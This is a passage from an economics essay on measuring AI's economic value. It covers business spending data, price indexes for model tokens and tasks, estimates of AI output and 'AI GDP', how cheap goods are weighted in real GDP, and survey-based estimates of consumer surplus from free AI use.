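Spending is far more uneven than use. The median firm on Ramp spent $16.32 per employee on AI in October 2026. Firms in the top 10% spent $801, and firms in the top 1% spent about $10,200. Kharazian estimates that 1% of businesses provide 80% of OpenAI and Anthropic's revenue in Ramp's data. Most of these heavy spenders are venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services. Ramp's adoption rate nearly doubled between the start of 2025 and March 2026, while average monthly spending on tokens rose thirteenfold.

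Token counts are the most direct measure of how much work AI systems are doing. In October, Ramp's customers spent 2.1% more on OpenAI tokens and 0.5% more on Anthropic tokens than in September, while the average price of a token fell 21%. If the price fell equally at both companies, customers bought about 29% more tokens from OpenAI and 27% more from Anthropic. However, the price data come only from customers who use Ramp's token-tracking product, and Ramp cautions that this group doesn't represent all of its AI spending. Tokens are also an imperfect unit of work, because a model that reasons at length can use many times more tokens than a simpler one to reach the same answer.

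Neither tokens nor adoption rates show directly whether people chat with AI or delegate whole tasks to it. Stevens (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, tries to infer this from the days on which businesses use tokens. AI agents that worked around the clock would use about 14% of the week's tokens on Sundays. The actual Sunday share fell from 9.8% in late 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as Sunday's share of ordinary card transactions. Stevens concludes that employees still start and supervise most AI use during working hours.

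The data are good evidence against the idea that AI systems run without people, but weaker evidence against the idea that people delegate work to them. If an engineer gives an agent several hours of work on a Tuesday morning, that use also falls on a weekday. Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the October spending that Ramp could assign to a department, which Kharazian attributes to their use of coding agents. A good deal of delegated work may therefore happen on weekdays.

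### The ceiling

Adoption can't exceed 100%, so it must stop growing at some point even if AI continues to improve. Researchers often describe the spread of a technology with an S-shaped curve, on which the adoption rate p grows each year by about

r × p × (1 − p),

where r is a constant that reflects how fast people copy each other. Growth peaks when half the population has adopted. At 90% adoption it is only about a third as fast as at the peak, because few people remain to be persuaded. An analyst who treats adoption as a measure of progress would see a slowdown, even if each user were getting much more from AI than before.

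Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* recommends tracking spending per employee instead of the adoption rate because the share of businesses using AI is "rapidly approaching 100%". That claim is premature for Ramp's own index, which rose one point in October to 56.8%. It is closer to the truth for the large organisations in McKinsey's survey, where adoption has little room left to grow.

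Even when adoption is well below its ceiling, it is a poor measure of capability. A worker who used a 2023 chatbot to tidy emails and a worker who now hands a day of programming to an agent each count as one user. During 2025, the share of workers using generative AI rose by less than a third in Bick and colleagues' survey, while the combined run-rate revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic more than quadrupled. The count of users did not reflect how much the models had improved or how much more heavily people used them.

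### What adoption measures well

Adoption rates measure how widely a technology has spread and whom it has yet to reach. In December 2024, Hartley and colleagues found that nearly half of workers with graduate degrees used generative AI, compared with about 20% of those with a high-school education or some college. Comparable surveys in other countries found rates below 25% in Italy, Canada and Japan in 2025, and about 40% or more in Ireland, the United Kingdom and Australia. Revenue figures can't show these differences because one heavy user can bring in as much revenue as a thousand light ones. Estimates of consumer surplus also rely on adoption data, since they multiply the number of users by the value each receives.

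Adoption rates also allow comparisons with older technologies. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), about 53% of the population took up generative AI in its first three years on the mass market, a faster spread than that of personal computers or the internet. But those technologies were harder to adopt. A household had to buy an expensive computer, and to use the internet it also needed a connection. When ChatGPT appeared, most people in rich countries already had a suitable device and could try it free. Its rapid spread shows that many people found it worth trying, but firms can take years to reorganise their work around a new technology, and fast adoption doesn't mean they will do so any sooner.

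## How can falling prices hide gains in capability?

Customers' spending on AI equals the price multiplied by the quantity they buy. If developers learn to run an equally good model at a tenth of the cost and pass the saving on, customers can buy ten times as much for the same money. Suppose a law firm pays $1 each for 1,000 AI-written contract summaries, and a year later pays 10 cents each for 10,000. The firm gets ten times as much work from AI, but the developer's revenue is $1,000 in both years.

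Whether revenue rises, falls or stands still depends on the price elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly buyers respond to a change in price. If the elasticity has a constant value ε, the quantity sold at a price P is proportional to P^(−ε), and revenue is proportional to

P^(1 − ε).

| Elasticity | Quantity after a tenfold price fall | Revenue after a tenfold price fall |
|---|---|---|
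| 0.5 | 3.2 times as much | 32% of what it was |
| 1 | 10 times as much | Unchanged |
| 1.5 | 32 times as much | 3.2 times what it was |

In Ramp's card data for October 2026, token prices were down 21% and spending was almost flat, which is close to the middle row. Taken at face value, these figures imply an elasticity slightly above 1. But one month is a small sample, and customers may have bought more for reasons unrelated to price, such as a better model or a new project. This second problem affects any elasticity estimated from AI revenue, since models improve while their prices fall.

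### Building a price index

Economists need a price index to separate price from quantity, and the main difficulty in building one is that the product keeps changing. Developers post a price per million tokens for each model. Those prices can stay flat for months while new models appear that do more for the same money.

In an invented market, two models are on sale in January. Basic has a capability of 1 and costs $2 per million tokens, and Strong has a capability of 2 and costs $8. By July, both are still on sale at the same prices, alongside two new models. New Basic has a capability of 2 and costs $2, and New Strong has a capability of 3 and costs $8. No seller has cut a price, yet a customer who needs a capability of 2 can now pay $2 instead of $8.

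A matched-model index compares each model's price with the same model's price a month earlier. Basic and Strong cost the same as before, so the index doesn't change. New Basic enters the comparison only in its second month, when it has an earlier price to compare against, so the index never includes the drop from $8 to $2.

An index based on performance tiers tracks the price of the cheapest model at each level of capability. The level 1 price stays at $2, and the level 2 price falls by 75%. Level 3 has no January price, so the index can't include it yet. If levels 1 and 2 get equal weight, the geometric average of their prices falls by 50%.

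A hedonic index uses a regression to estimate how price depends on quality and then removes the effect of quality. A simple version is

log p = α + βθ + δ,

where p is a model's price, θ is its capability, β is the increase in log price for each extra unit of capability, and δ takes a different value each month. The change in δ is the price change at constant capability. It equals

change in average log price − β × change in average capability.

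In the example, the average log price doesn't change, average capability rises from 1.5 to 2, and the regression gives a β of about 0.83, so the index falls by about 0.42 in logs, or 34%. This is smaller than the 50% fall found using performance tiers because the regression still includes the old Strong model at $8, although no informed customer would buy it.

Government statisticians have long made hedonic adjustments to computer prices. According to the economics blog Conversable Economist, the official US price of a computer fell by about three-quarters between 2005 and 2018. Few people paid three-quarters less, because the figure refers to a machine with the features of a standard 2005 model, which hardly anyone wanted by 2018.

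### A 39-fold rise in output

In *Measuring the AI Economy* (2026), Anton Korinek and Patrick McKelvey use performance tiers to estimate how much AI output the United States produces. Korinek is an economist at the University of Virginia and the Peterson Institute for International Economics, and McKelvey works at the Bank of Canada.

They use projections of data centres' power use and the characteristics of the chips inside to work out how many hours the chips ran, then multiply those hours by rental rates. This puts US spending on AI computing at $37 billion in 2023, $90 billion in 2024 and $219 billion in 2025, a rise of about 2.4-fold each year. They assume that half of the computing goes to inference and half to training and research.

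The inference price index uses records from OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives customers access to many developers' models, to track the cheapest model in each performance tier week by week. The index fell by about 97% a year, so each year a dollar bought 35 times as many tokens at a given level of performance. However, models' answers to benchmark questions also became about 2.2 times as long each year, and customers pay for every token. Dividing 35 by 2.2 gives a 16-fold annual fall in the effective price, or about 94%.

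Output is spending divided by price. Spending on inference rose 2.4-fold and the price fell 16-fold, so quality-adjusted inference output rose about 39-fold in a year. Spending data alone would show only the 2.4-fold increase.

If lower prices had caused all of the extra use, the elasticity of demand would be ln 39 ÷ ln 16, or about 1.3. The true value is probably lower, because spreading adoption would have raised use even at constant prices.

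Korinek and McKelvey treat training as investment. The amount of computing more than tripled each year, and they use an earlier estimate that the computing needed to train a model to a given level of performance falls by about two-thirds a year. Together, these changes raise training output nearly ninefold a year. Total AI production, which combines inference and training, grew about 24-fold in each of 2024 and 2025.

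### AI GDP

The two economists then imagine that all AI data centres and laboratories stood on an island that imported its electricity and labour. The island's GDP, which they call "AI GDP", would be what it produced minus what it imported. The calculation for 2025 was as follows.

| Component | 2025 |
|---|---|
| Training | $110 billion |
| AI services sold | $164 billion |
| Electricity | −$12 billion |
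| Labour | −$11 billion |
| AI GDP | $251 billion |

Korinek and McKelvey base the figure for services on an assumption that customers pay one and a half times the cost of the computing, not on actual sales. Starting from computing has the advantage of including free use, which revenue figures leave out. *Where is AI in GDP statistics?* (2026), their policy brief on the same work, urges statistics agencies to start compiling separate accounts for AI now, because such accounts take years to develop.

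AI GDP grew about 2.4-fold a year in nominal terms and about 27-fold a year after adjustment for quality. At the quality-adjusted rate, the $42 billion of 2023 grows in two years to $31 trillion at 2023 prices, roughly the size of the US economy. Nobody could have earned that much, because customers would have bought only a small fraction as much AI if the price had not collapsed.

Korinek and McKelvey acknowledge several weaknesses in their estimates. They have little information on developers' profit margins, so they assume that margins stayed constant. If customers had paid twice the cost of computing at the start of a year and one and a half times the cost at the end, inference output would have grown about 29-fold instead of 39-fold. They also guess that computing was split evenly between training and inference. A different but constant split wouldn't affect the growth rate, but if inference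 had gone from 40% to 60% of computing in a year, its output would have grown nearly 60-fold.

The more serious doubt is whether benchmark gains have matching economic value. Conversable Economist suggests that extra speed and power may be worth a lot to users up to some point and much less beyond it. Korinek and McKelvey agree that the link is uncertain, and add that people often use a more powerful model than a simple job needs. For example, a person who asks a much better model to correct the spelling in an email gets the same email. The 39-fold figure therefore measures what AI systems could do for the money and probably overstates the growth in what customers got from them.

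Korinek also works at the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI developer Anthropic. The paper discloses this and describes the research as part of his work at the university and the Peterson Institute. AI developers benefit when people believe that official statistics understate their industry's growth, so it helps that other researchers have measured the same prices with different data.

### A slower fall in posted prices

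Louis Zhu of the Oxford Internet Institute found a much slower decline. *The Price of Intelligence* uses 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models from 86 providers, and a capability scale estimated from 4,605 benchmark scores. From January 2025 to July 2026, the matched-model index fell by 7% a year, while the hedonic index fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%.

These two estimates use the same prices but differ because almost all of the improvement came from new models. The average price of the models on sale rose slightly, by 0.07 a year in logs, but their average capability also rose. At the going price of capability, that rise was equivalent to a price fall of 0.58. Half of the total decline came in two months, February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. Models already on sale contributed almost nothing to the decline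 in those months.

Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 5 in June 2026 at $2 per million input tokens and planned to raise the price to $3 in September, but cancelled the increase in August, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*. A matched-model index would have risen with the increase, but shows no change because Anthropic cancelled it. In either case, the index leaves out any advantage Sonnet 5 has over older models. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics uses matched models for software in the consumer price index, without a hedonic adjustment.

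Zhu's figures have changed. The August 2026 version of *The Price of Intelligence* reported annual falls of 0.10 with matched models and 0.73 after quality adjustment. Its August prices came from live web pages, while all the earlier prices came from archived ones. The set of listings changed almost completely between July and August, which made the index drop, although the 203 models with prices in both months had a median price change of zero. The November version stops at July and shows no fall in the hedonic index over the first seven months of 2026.

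The size of the decline also depends on the capability scale. Zhu used ten benchmarks to link older models to newer ones, and six of them showed signs that developers might have trained models on the test questions. Removing those six left the ranking of models almost unchanged, with a correlation of 0.998, but slowed the annual decline from 0.51 to 0.34, and the interval around the lower figure includes zero. Under another treatment of measurement error, the decline slowed from 0.89 to 0.38. The decline can change even when the ranking barely does because a hedonic index depends on the distances between models' scores as well as their order.

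Even the fastest of these declines, 0.89 in logs or 59% a year, is far slower than Korinek and McKelvey's 97%, although both describe the price of a token at constant capability. Part of the gap arises because Korinek and McKelvey follow the cheapest model in each tier, while Zhu includes every listing. However, Zhu's lowest price among models above the median capability of January 2025 fell by just 37% a year, and by 57% for models in the top quarter of that month's range.

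The choice of models and their weights probably matters more. Zhu had OpenRouter usage data for 56 models in 2025. The hedonic index for these models alone fell by 86% a year, and weighting them by the number of tokens customers used increased the rate of decline to 95%. This is close to the rate found by Korinek and McKelvey, who also relied on OpenRouter. OpenRouter's customers appear to have concentrated on the models whose value improved fastest, while an unweighted index gives equal weight to models that hardly anyone buys.

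Timing explains some of the remaining difference between the estimates, since Korinek and McKelvey's end in 2025, before Zhu's index stopped falling. But earlier data don't always show a faster decline. The OECD's *Developments in Artificial Intelligence markets* covers image, audio and video models as well as text, and its quality-adjusted index fell by about 80% between March 2023 and January 2025, or 58% a year.

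An index meant to measure output should give more weight to the models people use most, which favours the faster rates of price decline. But a bank with a long-term contract can't switch models as easily as a developer on OpenRouter. Many large firms also pay privately negotiated prices that neither index includes.

### The price of a token and the price of a task

Customers pay for tokens but want finished work, and the prices of the two can move in opposite directions. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives an example from FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27%. In December, GPT-5.2 reached the same score with about 5 million. Its tokens cost about three times as much, but the total cost was about two-thirds lower.

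In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) measured the price of completed work directly. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest posted price of those tokens, using data from April 2024 to November 2025. Among the models that offered the best value, the price of achieving a given benchmark score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. After allowing for cheaper hardware and stronger competition, they attribute about a threefold fall each year to better algorithms.

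Epoch AI had earlier published a much wider range. In data up to March 2025, the token price of matching a given model's score fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. For example, the lowest price for matching GPT-4's score on a set of PhD-level science questions fell from $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023 to $0.12 in December 2024. The fastest declines were all recent, and Epoch AI warned that they might not last.

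Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons why their rates are lower: they count the extra tokens that newer models use, they leave out the first years of the market, when prices may have fallen unusually fast, and they have far more models for each benchmark. Epoch AI now considers its earlier range weak evidence, partly because it didn't account for models that reason at length and partly because developers can train cheap models to do well on familiar tests.

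The most recent estimate is closer to the top of Gundlach and colleagues' range. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. That cost fell by about 47% per quarter from 2023, or 13-fold per year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) compares this with DNA sequencing, whose price fell about one-fourth as fast.

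Their main example shows a faster price decline than the average. On GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in physics, chemistry and biology, an OpenAI o3 model could score 75% in January 2025 for about 30 cents a question. GPT-5.6 Luna scored about the same in mid-2026 for $0.0004 a question. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, calls this a roughly 725-fold decline, which works out to at least 80-fold a year. This figure covers one score on one old and popular test, so it is a poor guide to the price of AI work in general.

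All of these rates are biased toward overstating how far the price of useful work has fallen. Developers often use distillation, which trains a small, cheap model to imitate the output of a large one. Epoch AI notes that distilled models tend to be more brittle than their benchmark scores suggest. If the cheap model matches the expensive one on a benchmark but not on a customer's messier problem, the price of equally useful work has fallen by less than the price of an equal score.

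The best models have meanwhile become more expensive to use. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running the leading models on their benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models were larger and reasoned for longer. In one extreme case, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run o3 on ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles. The researchers also estimate that GPQA Diamond scores improved about half as fast when cost was held constant, so around half of the apparent improvement coincided with higher spending on each answer.

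*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) finds a similar split in posted token prices. The price of economy models halved every 1.1 years, while flagship prices showed no steady decline. The flagship result is weaker than it looks, because the paper defines a flagship as a model that costs more than $5 per million input tokens. A top model that launches at $4 counts as mid-tier, so flagship prices can't fall below $5.

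The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that the rising cost of the best models will be a lasting burden, because recent training methods mostly teach models to use longer reasoning well, and customers pay for that reasoning every time they use the model. Epoch AI replies that the burden is temporary for any particular task. If a model can first do a job for $50,000 and the cost falls tenfold each year, the same job costs $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. Both can be right, because a customer who keeps moving to the newest model never benefits from the decline.

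A firm that needs AI only to sort its incoming mail can switch to ever cheaper models, so its spending falls unless it has more mail to sort. But a firm that uses the newest model for its hardest engineering problems may spend more every year. Revenue growth therefore depends heavily on demand for the newest capabilities, while steep falls in the price of older ones can leave revenue flat or even reduce it.

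In the August version of the paper, Zhu claimed that the price per completed task had stopped falling because reasoning models' token use was growing faster than token prices were falling. Zhu has withdrawn this result. Zhu had taken the token counts from a single measurement in the summer of 2026 and applied them to all the earlier months, and the revised estimates are too uncertain to show whether the price rose or fell. They also cover only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Roodman's data, so they don't contradict the 13-fold decline.

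The price estimates imply very different rates of output growth. The last column of this table applies each estimate to the same 2.4-fold annual rise in spending.

| Source | What it prices | Annual fall in price | Implied annual growth in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Price of Intelligence*, matched models | A token from the same model | 1.07-fold | 2.6-fold |
| *The Price of Intelligence*, hedonic | A token at constant capability | 1.7-fold | 4-fold |
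| Gundlach and colleagues | A benchmark run at a constant score | 5- to 10-fold | 12- to 24-fold |
| Roodman | A benchmark question at a constant score | 13-fold | 31-fold |
| Korinek and McKelvey | An answer at constant performance | 16-fold | 39-fold |

The rows cover different periods and models, so they aren't strict alternatives. But the choice of price index changes the answer by a factor of 15, much more than any plausible error in margins or in the split between training and inference. Output grows faster than spending under every method, but we can't tell from these data whether the difference is small or enormous.

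### Cheap goods in real GDP

Even with a perfect price index for AI, statisticians would still have to combine AI with everything else the economy produces. *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?* (Wentworth, 2021) argues that the usual method gives little weight to the products that have improved most. Real GDP values the output of different years at the same set of prices, usually taken from a recent year in long-run comparisons. A product that used to be expensive and is now almost free therefore counts for almost nothing in every year compared. Real GDP growth then mostly reflects goods such as housing, whose production hasn't changed much.

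A hypothetical economy produces only haircuts and AI answers. In the first year it sells 100 of each at $10 apiece. In the second year it sells 100 haircuts at $10 and 10,000 answers at 10 cents. Customers spend $1,000 on each product in both years, so nominal GDP stays at $2,000.

| Prices used | Real GDP, first year | Real GDP, second year | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-year prices | $2,000 | $101,000 | 50.5-fold |
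| Second-year prices | $1,010 | $2,000 | 2-fold |

A hundredfold increase in AI answers raises real GDP about fiftyfold at first-year prices but only doubles it at second-year prices. Neither set of prices is wrong. Similar discrepancies became a practical problem for the US accounts when computer prices collapsed, and in 1996 BEA switched to chain weighting. This method calculates growth between neighbouring periods at both the earlier and the later prices, takes the geometric average, and multiplies the results together over time. For the haircut economy, the geometric average of 50.5 and 1.98 gives a tenfold increase.

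Chain weighting removes the need to pick one base year, but a product's weight still depends on how much people spend on it. When changes are gradual, real GDP growth is roughly the sum of each product's quantity growth multiplied by its share of spending at the time. If AI accounts for a steady 1% of spending and its quantity rises tenfold over a year, it adds about 2.3% to real GDP. This is a large contribution for a single product, but someone looking only at GDP would have little reason to suspect a tenfold increase.

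How falling prices change AI's share of GDP depends on the elasticity of demand. With an elasticity of 1, AI keeps its 1% share however cheap it gets. With an elasticity of 0.5, a hundredfold fall in price raises the quantity only tenfold, so spending on AI drops to a tenth and its share to about 0.1%. Further improvements then barely affect GDP. If the elasticity is above 1, AI's share grows as its price falls, and further improvements affect GDP more. Korinek and McKelvey compare AI with semiconductors, whose output rose enormously for decades while their share of GDP stayed modest and fairly stable.

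The two economists also calculate an upper limit for the effect on GDP. If all the quality improvements in their data had passed directly into final output, US real GDP growth would have been 2 percentage points higher in 2024 and 4 points higher in 2025. The true effect must be much smaller, because most AI services are intermediate inputs, which affect GDP only through the goods and services that firms make with them.

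Wentworth concludes that real GDP would look smooth even after a massive jump in AI, because it would be calculated using prices from after the jump. This is too strong for chain-weighted figures, which weight AI's growth by its share of spending while prices are falling. Wentworth knows that the official figures are chain-weighted, but considers the argument roughly right for large changes over long periods. The argument holds best when demand is inelastic and AI's share of spending shrinks.

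A commenter on Wentworth's post objected for a different reason, arguing that cheap goods should have a low weight. If people always spend a fixed share of their income on each product, chain-weighted GDP tracks their welfare exactly, however far any price falls. A big fall in price doesn't prove that a product matters. Wine made in 2058 can't be bought today at any price and will be affordable in 2058, but this infinite fall in price will hardly improve anyone's life. Wentworth accepted most of the technical argument and replied that the weights are low whether or not they are the right ones for measuring welfare.

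A low weight in GDP hides progress in the technology itself. It is a reasonable guide to small changes in how well off buyers are, because a market price reflects what one more unit is worth to the people who buy it, but it is a poor guide to large changes. A person who now pays a tenth of a cent for an answer might have paid $10 for the first and most useful answer of the day, yet GDP counts that answer at a tenth of a cent, the same as any other.

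## What is free use of AI worth?

GDP counts an AI answer at its price, so a free answer adds nothing. The computing used to produce it adds nothing on net either. If a developer pays a cloud platform $8 to run a free chatbot for one user for a month, the platform's value added rises by $8, but the developer's falls by $8 because it has no sale to offset the cost. Advertising makes little difference, because a shoe company's payment for an ad in the chatbot is an intermediate input to shoes. Free use can even remove output from GDP, as when a family stops paying a tutor $200 a month because a free chatbot explains the homework well enough.

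Much AI use is domestic. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (Blank, Schubert and Zhang, 2026) cites an OpenAI report that 69% of messages in consumer ChatGPT are unrelated to work. The researchers studied browsing on home computers in more than 200,000 US households from 2021 to 2024. Adopting ChatGPT led households to spend more time on leisure sites, but didn't change their time on productive tasks such as studying and job hunting. Using a model of how people divide their time, the researchers infer that ChatGPT made those productive tasks 76% to 176% more efficient.

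The size of that gain is uncertain. To separate the effect of ChatGPT from other differences between households, Blank and colleagues predicted adoption from the time each household spent in 2021 on sites a chatbot could replace. A household one standard deviation higher on this measure was only 2.5 percentage points more likely to adopt, so even a small flaw in the method would greatly change the result. The estimated increase in leisure browsing, about 4.5-fold, is suspiciously large, and the records leave out phones.

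### Putting a price on giving AI up

Economists estimate the dollar value of free use with choice experiments, in which they offer people money to go without a good and record who accepts. The smallest payment a person would take is their willingness to accept (WTA). Subscribers who give up AI also save their subscription fee, so their WTA is already net of that fee and measures consumer surplus.

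Each person answers yes or no to a single offer, which shows only whether their WTA is above or below that amount. Researchers therefore vary the offer at random and build a demand curve from the share of people who refuse each one. Collis's *Measuring the consumer benefits of digital technologies and AI* gives the refusal rates from an early survey of generative AI users. The last column of this table shows the area under the curve between each offer and the one before, with straight lines connecting the points, starting from 100% at $0.

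| Offer for one month without AI | Share who kept AI | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 55.9% | $0.78 |
| $3 | 50.6% | $1.07 |
| $7 | 46.5% | $1.94 |
| $20 | 42.1% | $5.76 |
| $55 | 28.4% | $12.34 |
| $150 | 27.5% | $26.55 |
| $400 | 12.2% | $49.63 |

The total area is $98, the mean WTA that Collis reports. Half of it comes from the last row, and 44% of users would have given up AI for a dollar.

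Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis, Felix Eggers, Sophia Kazinnik and David Nguyen applied this method in an April 2026 paper from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. They surveyed 1,491 US users of generative AI in July 2025 and 1,908 in March 2026, recruiting them online with quotas for age, gender and ethnicity. The key question was whether the respondent would give up all AI tools like ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude or Copilot for one month, starting the next morning. Each person saw one of seven offers for doing so: $1, $10, $20, $50, $100, $200 or $500.

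The economists fitted a logit curve to the answers, in which the share of users who accept an offer of p dollars is

Λ(α + β ln p),

where Λ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. The median WTA is the offer that half of users would accept, exp(−α/β). The mean is the area under the curve of refusals, 1 − Λ, from $0 to $500. The published median and mean for March 2026 imply an α of about −1.0 and a β of about 0.41. On that curve, 27% of users would give up AI for $1, half would do so for about $11 and 71% would do so for $100.

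Annual consumer surplus is then mean WTA × number of users × 12.

| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean WTA per month | $98 | $124.50 |
| Adults aged 18–64 | 205.8 million | 206.3 million |
| Share using generative AI | 48% | 56% |
| Users | 98.8 million | 115.3 million |
| Consumer surplus per year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

The usage rates come from Bick and colleagues' survey. The total is too low because it excludes users over 64. The growth between the two dates is probably overstated, because the 48% usage rate used for July 2025 dates from February. Bick and colleagues found a rate of 55% in August, which would put the July surplus at about $133 billion. The surplus would then have grown by 29% by March, instead of 48%.

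### Surplus and better models

By July 2026, the total had reached $183 billion, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's latest survey. All of the growth since March came from new users. The average value per user fell slightly, even though developers released better models in those months, including Claude Sonnet 5 in June.

The fall may be noise. In March, only about 270 people answered each offer, so the mean has a margin of error of roughly $10. Late adopters may also need AI less than early ones, which would lower the average. WTA also depends on the alternatives. If the AI answers in search engines improve alongside chatbots, people lose less by going without a chatbot. The $500 limit also hides gains among the heaviest users. A programmer who would have refused $500 in March is counted at $500 in both March and July, even if better models have raised the true value to $5,000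 by July. Surplus per user can therefore stay flat while capability improves quickly.

The longer record does show AI becoming more valuable to its typical user. In December 2024, a small survey of 502 people found a median WTA of $0.52. For 2025, the April paper gives a median of $3.39 in its table of results but $2.27 in the text. For March 2026, it gives about $11.40, more than triple even the higher 2025 figure.

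*Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025) links surplus to model quality more directly. The data come from LMArena, a website where users type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Caoui used the votes to estimate how much people value different features of an answer, and calculated the surplus from the models on offer at each date. Between July 2024 and July 2025, surplus per user rose 38% if people choose the best model for each request, or 54% if they stay with one company. Model intelligence, which Caoui measures by benchmark scores, reasoning ability and the amount of text a model can handle, accounted for 61% of the average user's gain and 71% of the gain in coding. The rest came from qualities such as tone, readability and formatting.

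Votes show which answers people prefer, but not what those answers are worth in dollars. Caoui therefore took $98 a month as the value in 2024, which implies $135 to $151 by July 2025. The Stanford survey that month found only $98.

The two $98 figures may come from the same answers. Collis dates the survey in the table of refusal rates to the end of 2024, but its curve drops below 50% just above $3, close to the paper's 2025 median of $3.39. Collis multiplied the $98 by 82.3 million users to get a surplus of $97 billion for 2024. If there was only one survey, the increase from $97 billion to $116 billion comes entirely from a higher count of users. The top offer would also have changed from $400 to $500 before the March 2026 survey. On the March curve, the range from $400 to $500 adds about $18 to the mean, which would account for most of the $26.50 rise.

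### How much depends on the highest offer

The March 2026 curve falls so slowly that the mean depends largely on the choice of upper limit. Because β is below 1, the area under the curve, and therefore the mean, grows without bound as the limit rises. The next table shows the mean under other limits, calculated from the parameters implied by the published results.

| Value assigned to each user | Per month | Total per year |
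|---|---|---|
| Median | about $11 | $16 billion |
| Mean with a $200 limit | about $65 | $90 billion |
| Mean with a $500 limit (published) | $124.50 | $172 billion |
| Mean with a $1,000 limit | about $200 | $280 billion |

In March, 12% of respondents refused $500. Even with their valuations capped at $500, they contribute $60 of the $124.50 mean. The fitted curve predicts that about 17.5% would refuse $500, so it may overstate the mean even with the cap. The economists consider the cap conservative because some people who refused $500 would also have refused more. But a yes-or-no question can't distinguish a person who depends on AI from one who dislikes the idea of being paid to give something up.

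The blog post *What AI is actually worth* objects that a few enthusiasts raise the average, and proposes the median-based estimate of $16 billion instead. But multiplying the median by the number of users doesn't give their total surplus. If nine people value AI at nothing and one values it at $100, the group's surplus is $100, although its median is zero.

The economist Paul Krugman wrote in 2026 that hardly any of the benefits of AI reach regular Americans. Smith (2026), in *What the AI boom is doing for Americans*, replies that Krugman has ignored several kinds of benefit, including those to consumers. The Stanford estimates put the average user's gain at about $1,500 a year and the median user's at about $140. The median is the better guide to what a typical user gains. Krugman's claim is too strong for people who use AI, but the typical gain is modest.

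### Answers without money at stake

Nobody in the Stanford surveys had to give up AI or was paid to do so. Researchers can make such questions more realistic by carrying out some of the choices. In *Measuring Social Media Network Effects* (2025), respondents chose between keeping Instagram and leaving it for a month at each of several prices. The researchers promised to select 1 in 150 respondents at random, pick one choice from each, and pay those who had agreed to leave and did so. Because any choice might be carried out, respondents had a reason to answer honestly.

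Using real offers instead of hypothetical ones could raise or lower the estimate. Economists usually worry that people exaggerate in hypothetical surveys, but Collis reports that valuations of Facebook were 3.5 times as high when the offers were real. The Stanford economists reply that any bias probably affects each survey equally, so changes over time are more reliable than the level. That is reasonable as long as the questions and offers stay the same.

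In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid people to stop using AI. They screened 7,900 US ChatGPT users, of whom 2,895 (37%) were willing to stop for $40 a week, or about $173 a month. The Stanford curve predicts that about three-quarters of users would accept that amount. This isn't a clean test of the prediction, because the 2,895 may exclude people who were willing to stop but failed other requirements, such as using ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day.

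The experiment gives better evidence about what people's valuations leave out. Zhao and colleagues randomly assigned 625 users to stop using AI for either two weeks or one day. The two-week group became slightly less lonely, by a tenth of a standard deviation, and met more people in person. Some said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from AI. Their working time and general mood didn't change significantly. More people dropped out of the one-day group, which makes the comparison somewhat less reliable. Still, the result suggests that people can put a price on giving up a product without considering all its effects on their lives.

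Social pressure can also inflate the total. *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption* (Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues, 2025) found that parents would pay more for an AI learning tool for their teenagers when more other teenagers used it, and that social forces raised the amount by more than 60%. Parents are therefore paying partly to keep up with other families, which would be unnecessary if every family gave up the tool. Adding up individual valuations overstates what these families would lose together.

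### Payments, samples and work

People typically demand more to give up a good than they would pay to acquire it. *What AI is actually worth* therefore divides the Stanford mean by seven, the average ratio in a 2002 review by John Horowitz and Kenneth McConnell. This reduces the value to about $17 a month and the total to $24 billion a year. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite the same review but argue that willingness to accept (WTA) is the right measure for people who already have a good. The choice depends on whether access to AI is treated as something users already own or still have to buy. An average ratio across many goods also may not fit chatbots.

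People give low figures when asked directly what they would pay for AI. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), the median amount people would pay each month for an AI agent ranged from $2 for mental health and emotional support to $8.99 for help at work. These amounts are of the same order as the Stanford median, though they are for agents with particular purposes rather than AI tools as a whole.

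People who answer online surveys may also use AI more than other users do. The Stanford economists partly avoid this problem by taking the number of users from another survey, but the average value still comes from their own sample. A quarter of their respondents had a subscription paid for by themselves or their employer. *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026) found a much lower rate in card records covering 174 million US consumers. In April 2026, only 2.9% of consumers paid for a service from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI, or about 5% of users if 56% of consumers use AI. Employers' subscriptions and smaller providers explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it. The share of heavy users in the sample affects the estimate a great deal, because the median WTA of regular users was about $37 higher than that of infrequent users.

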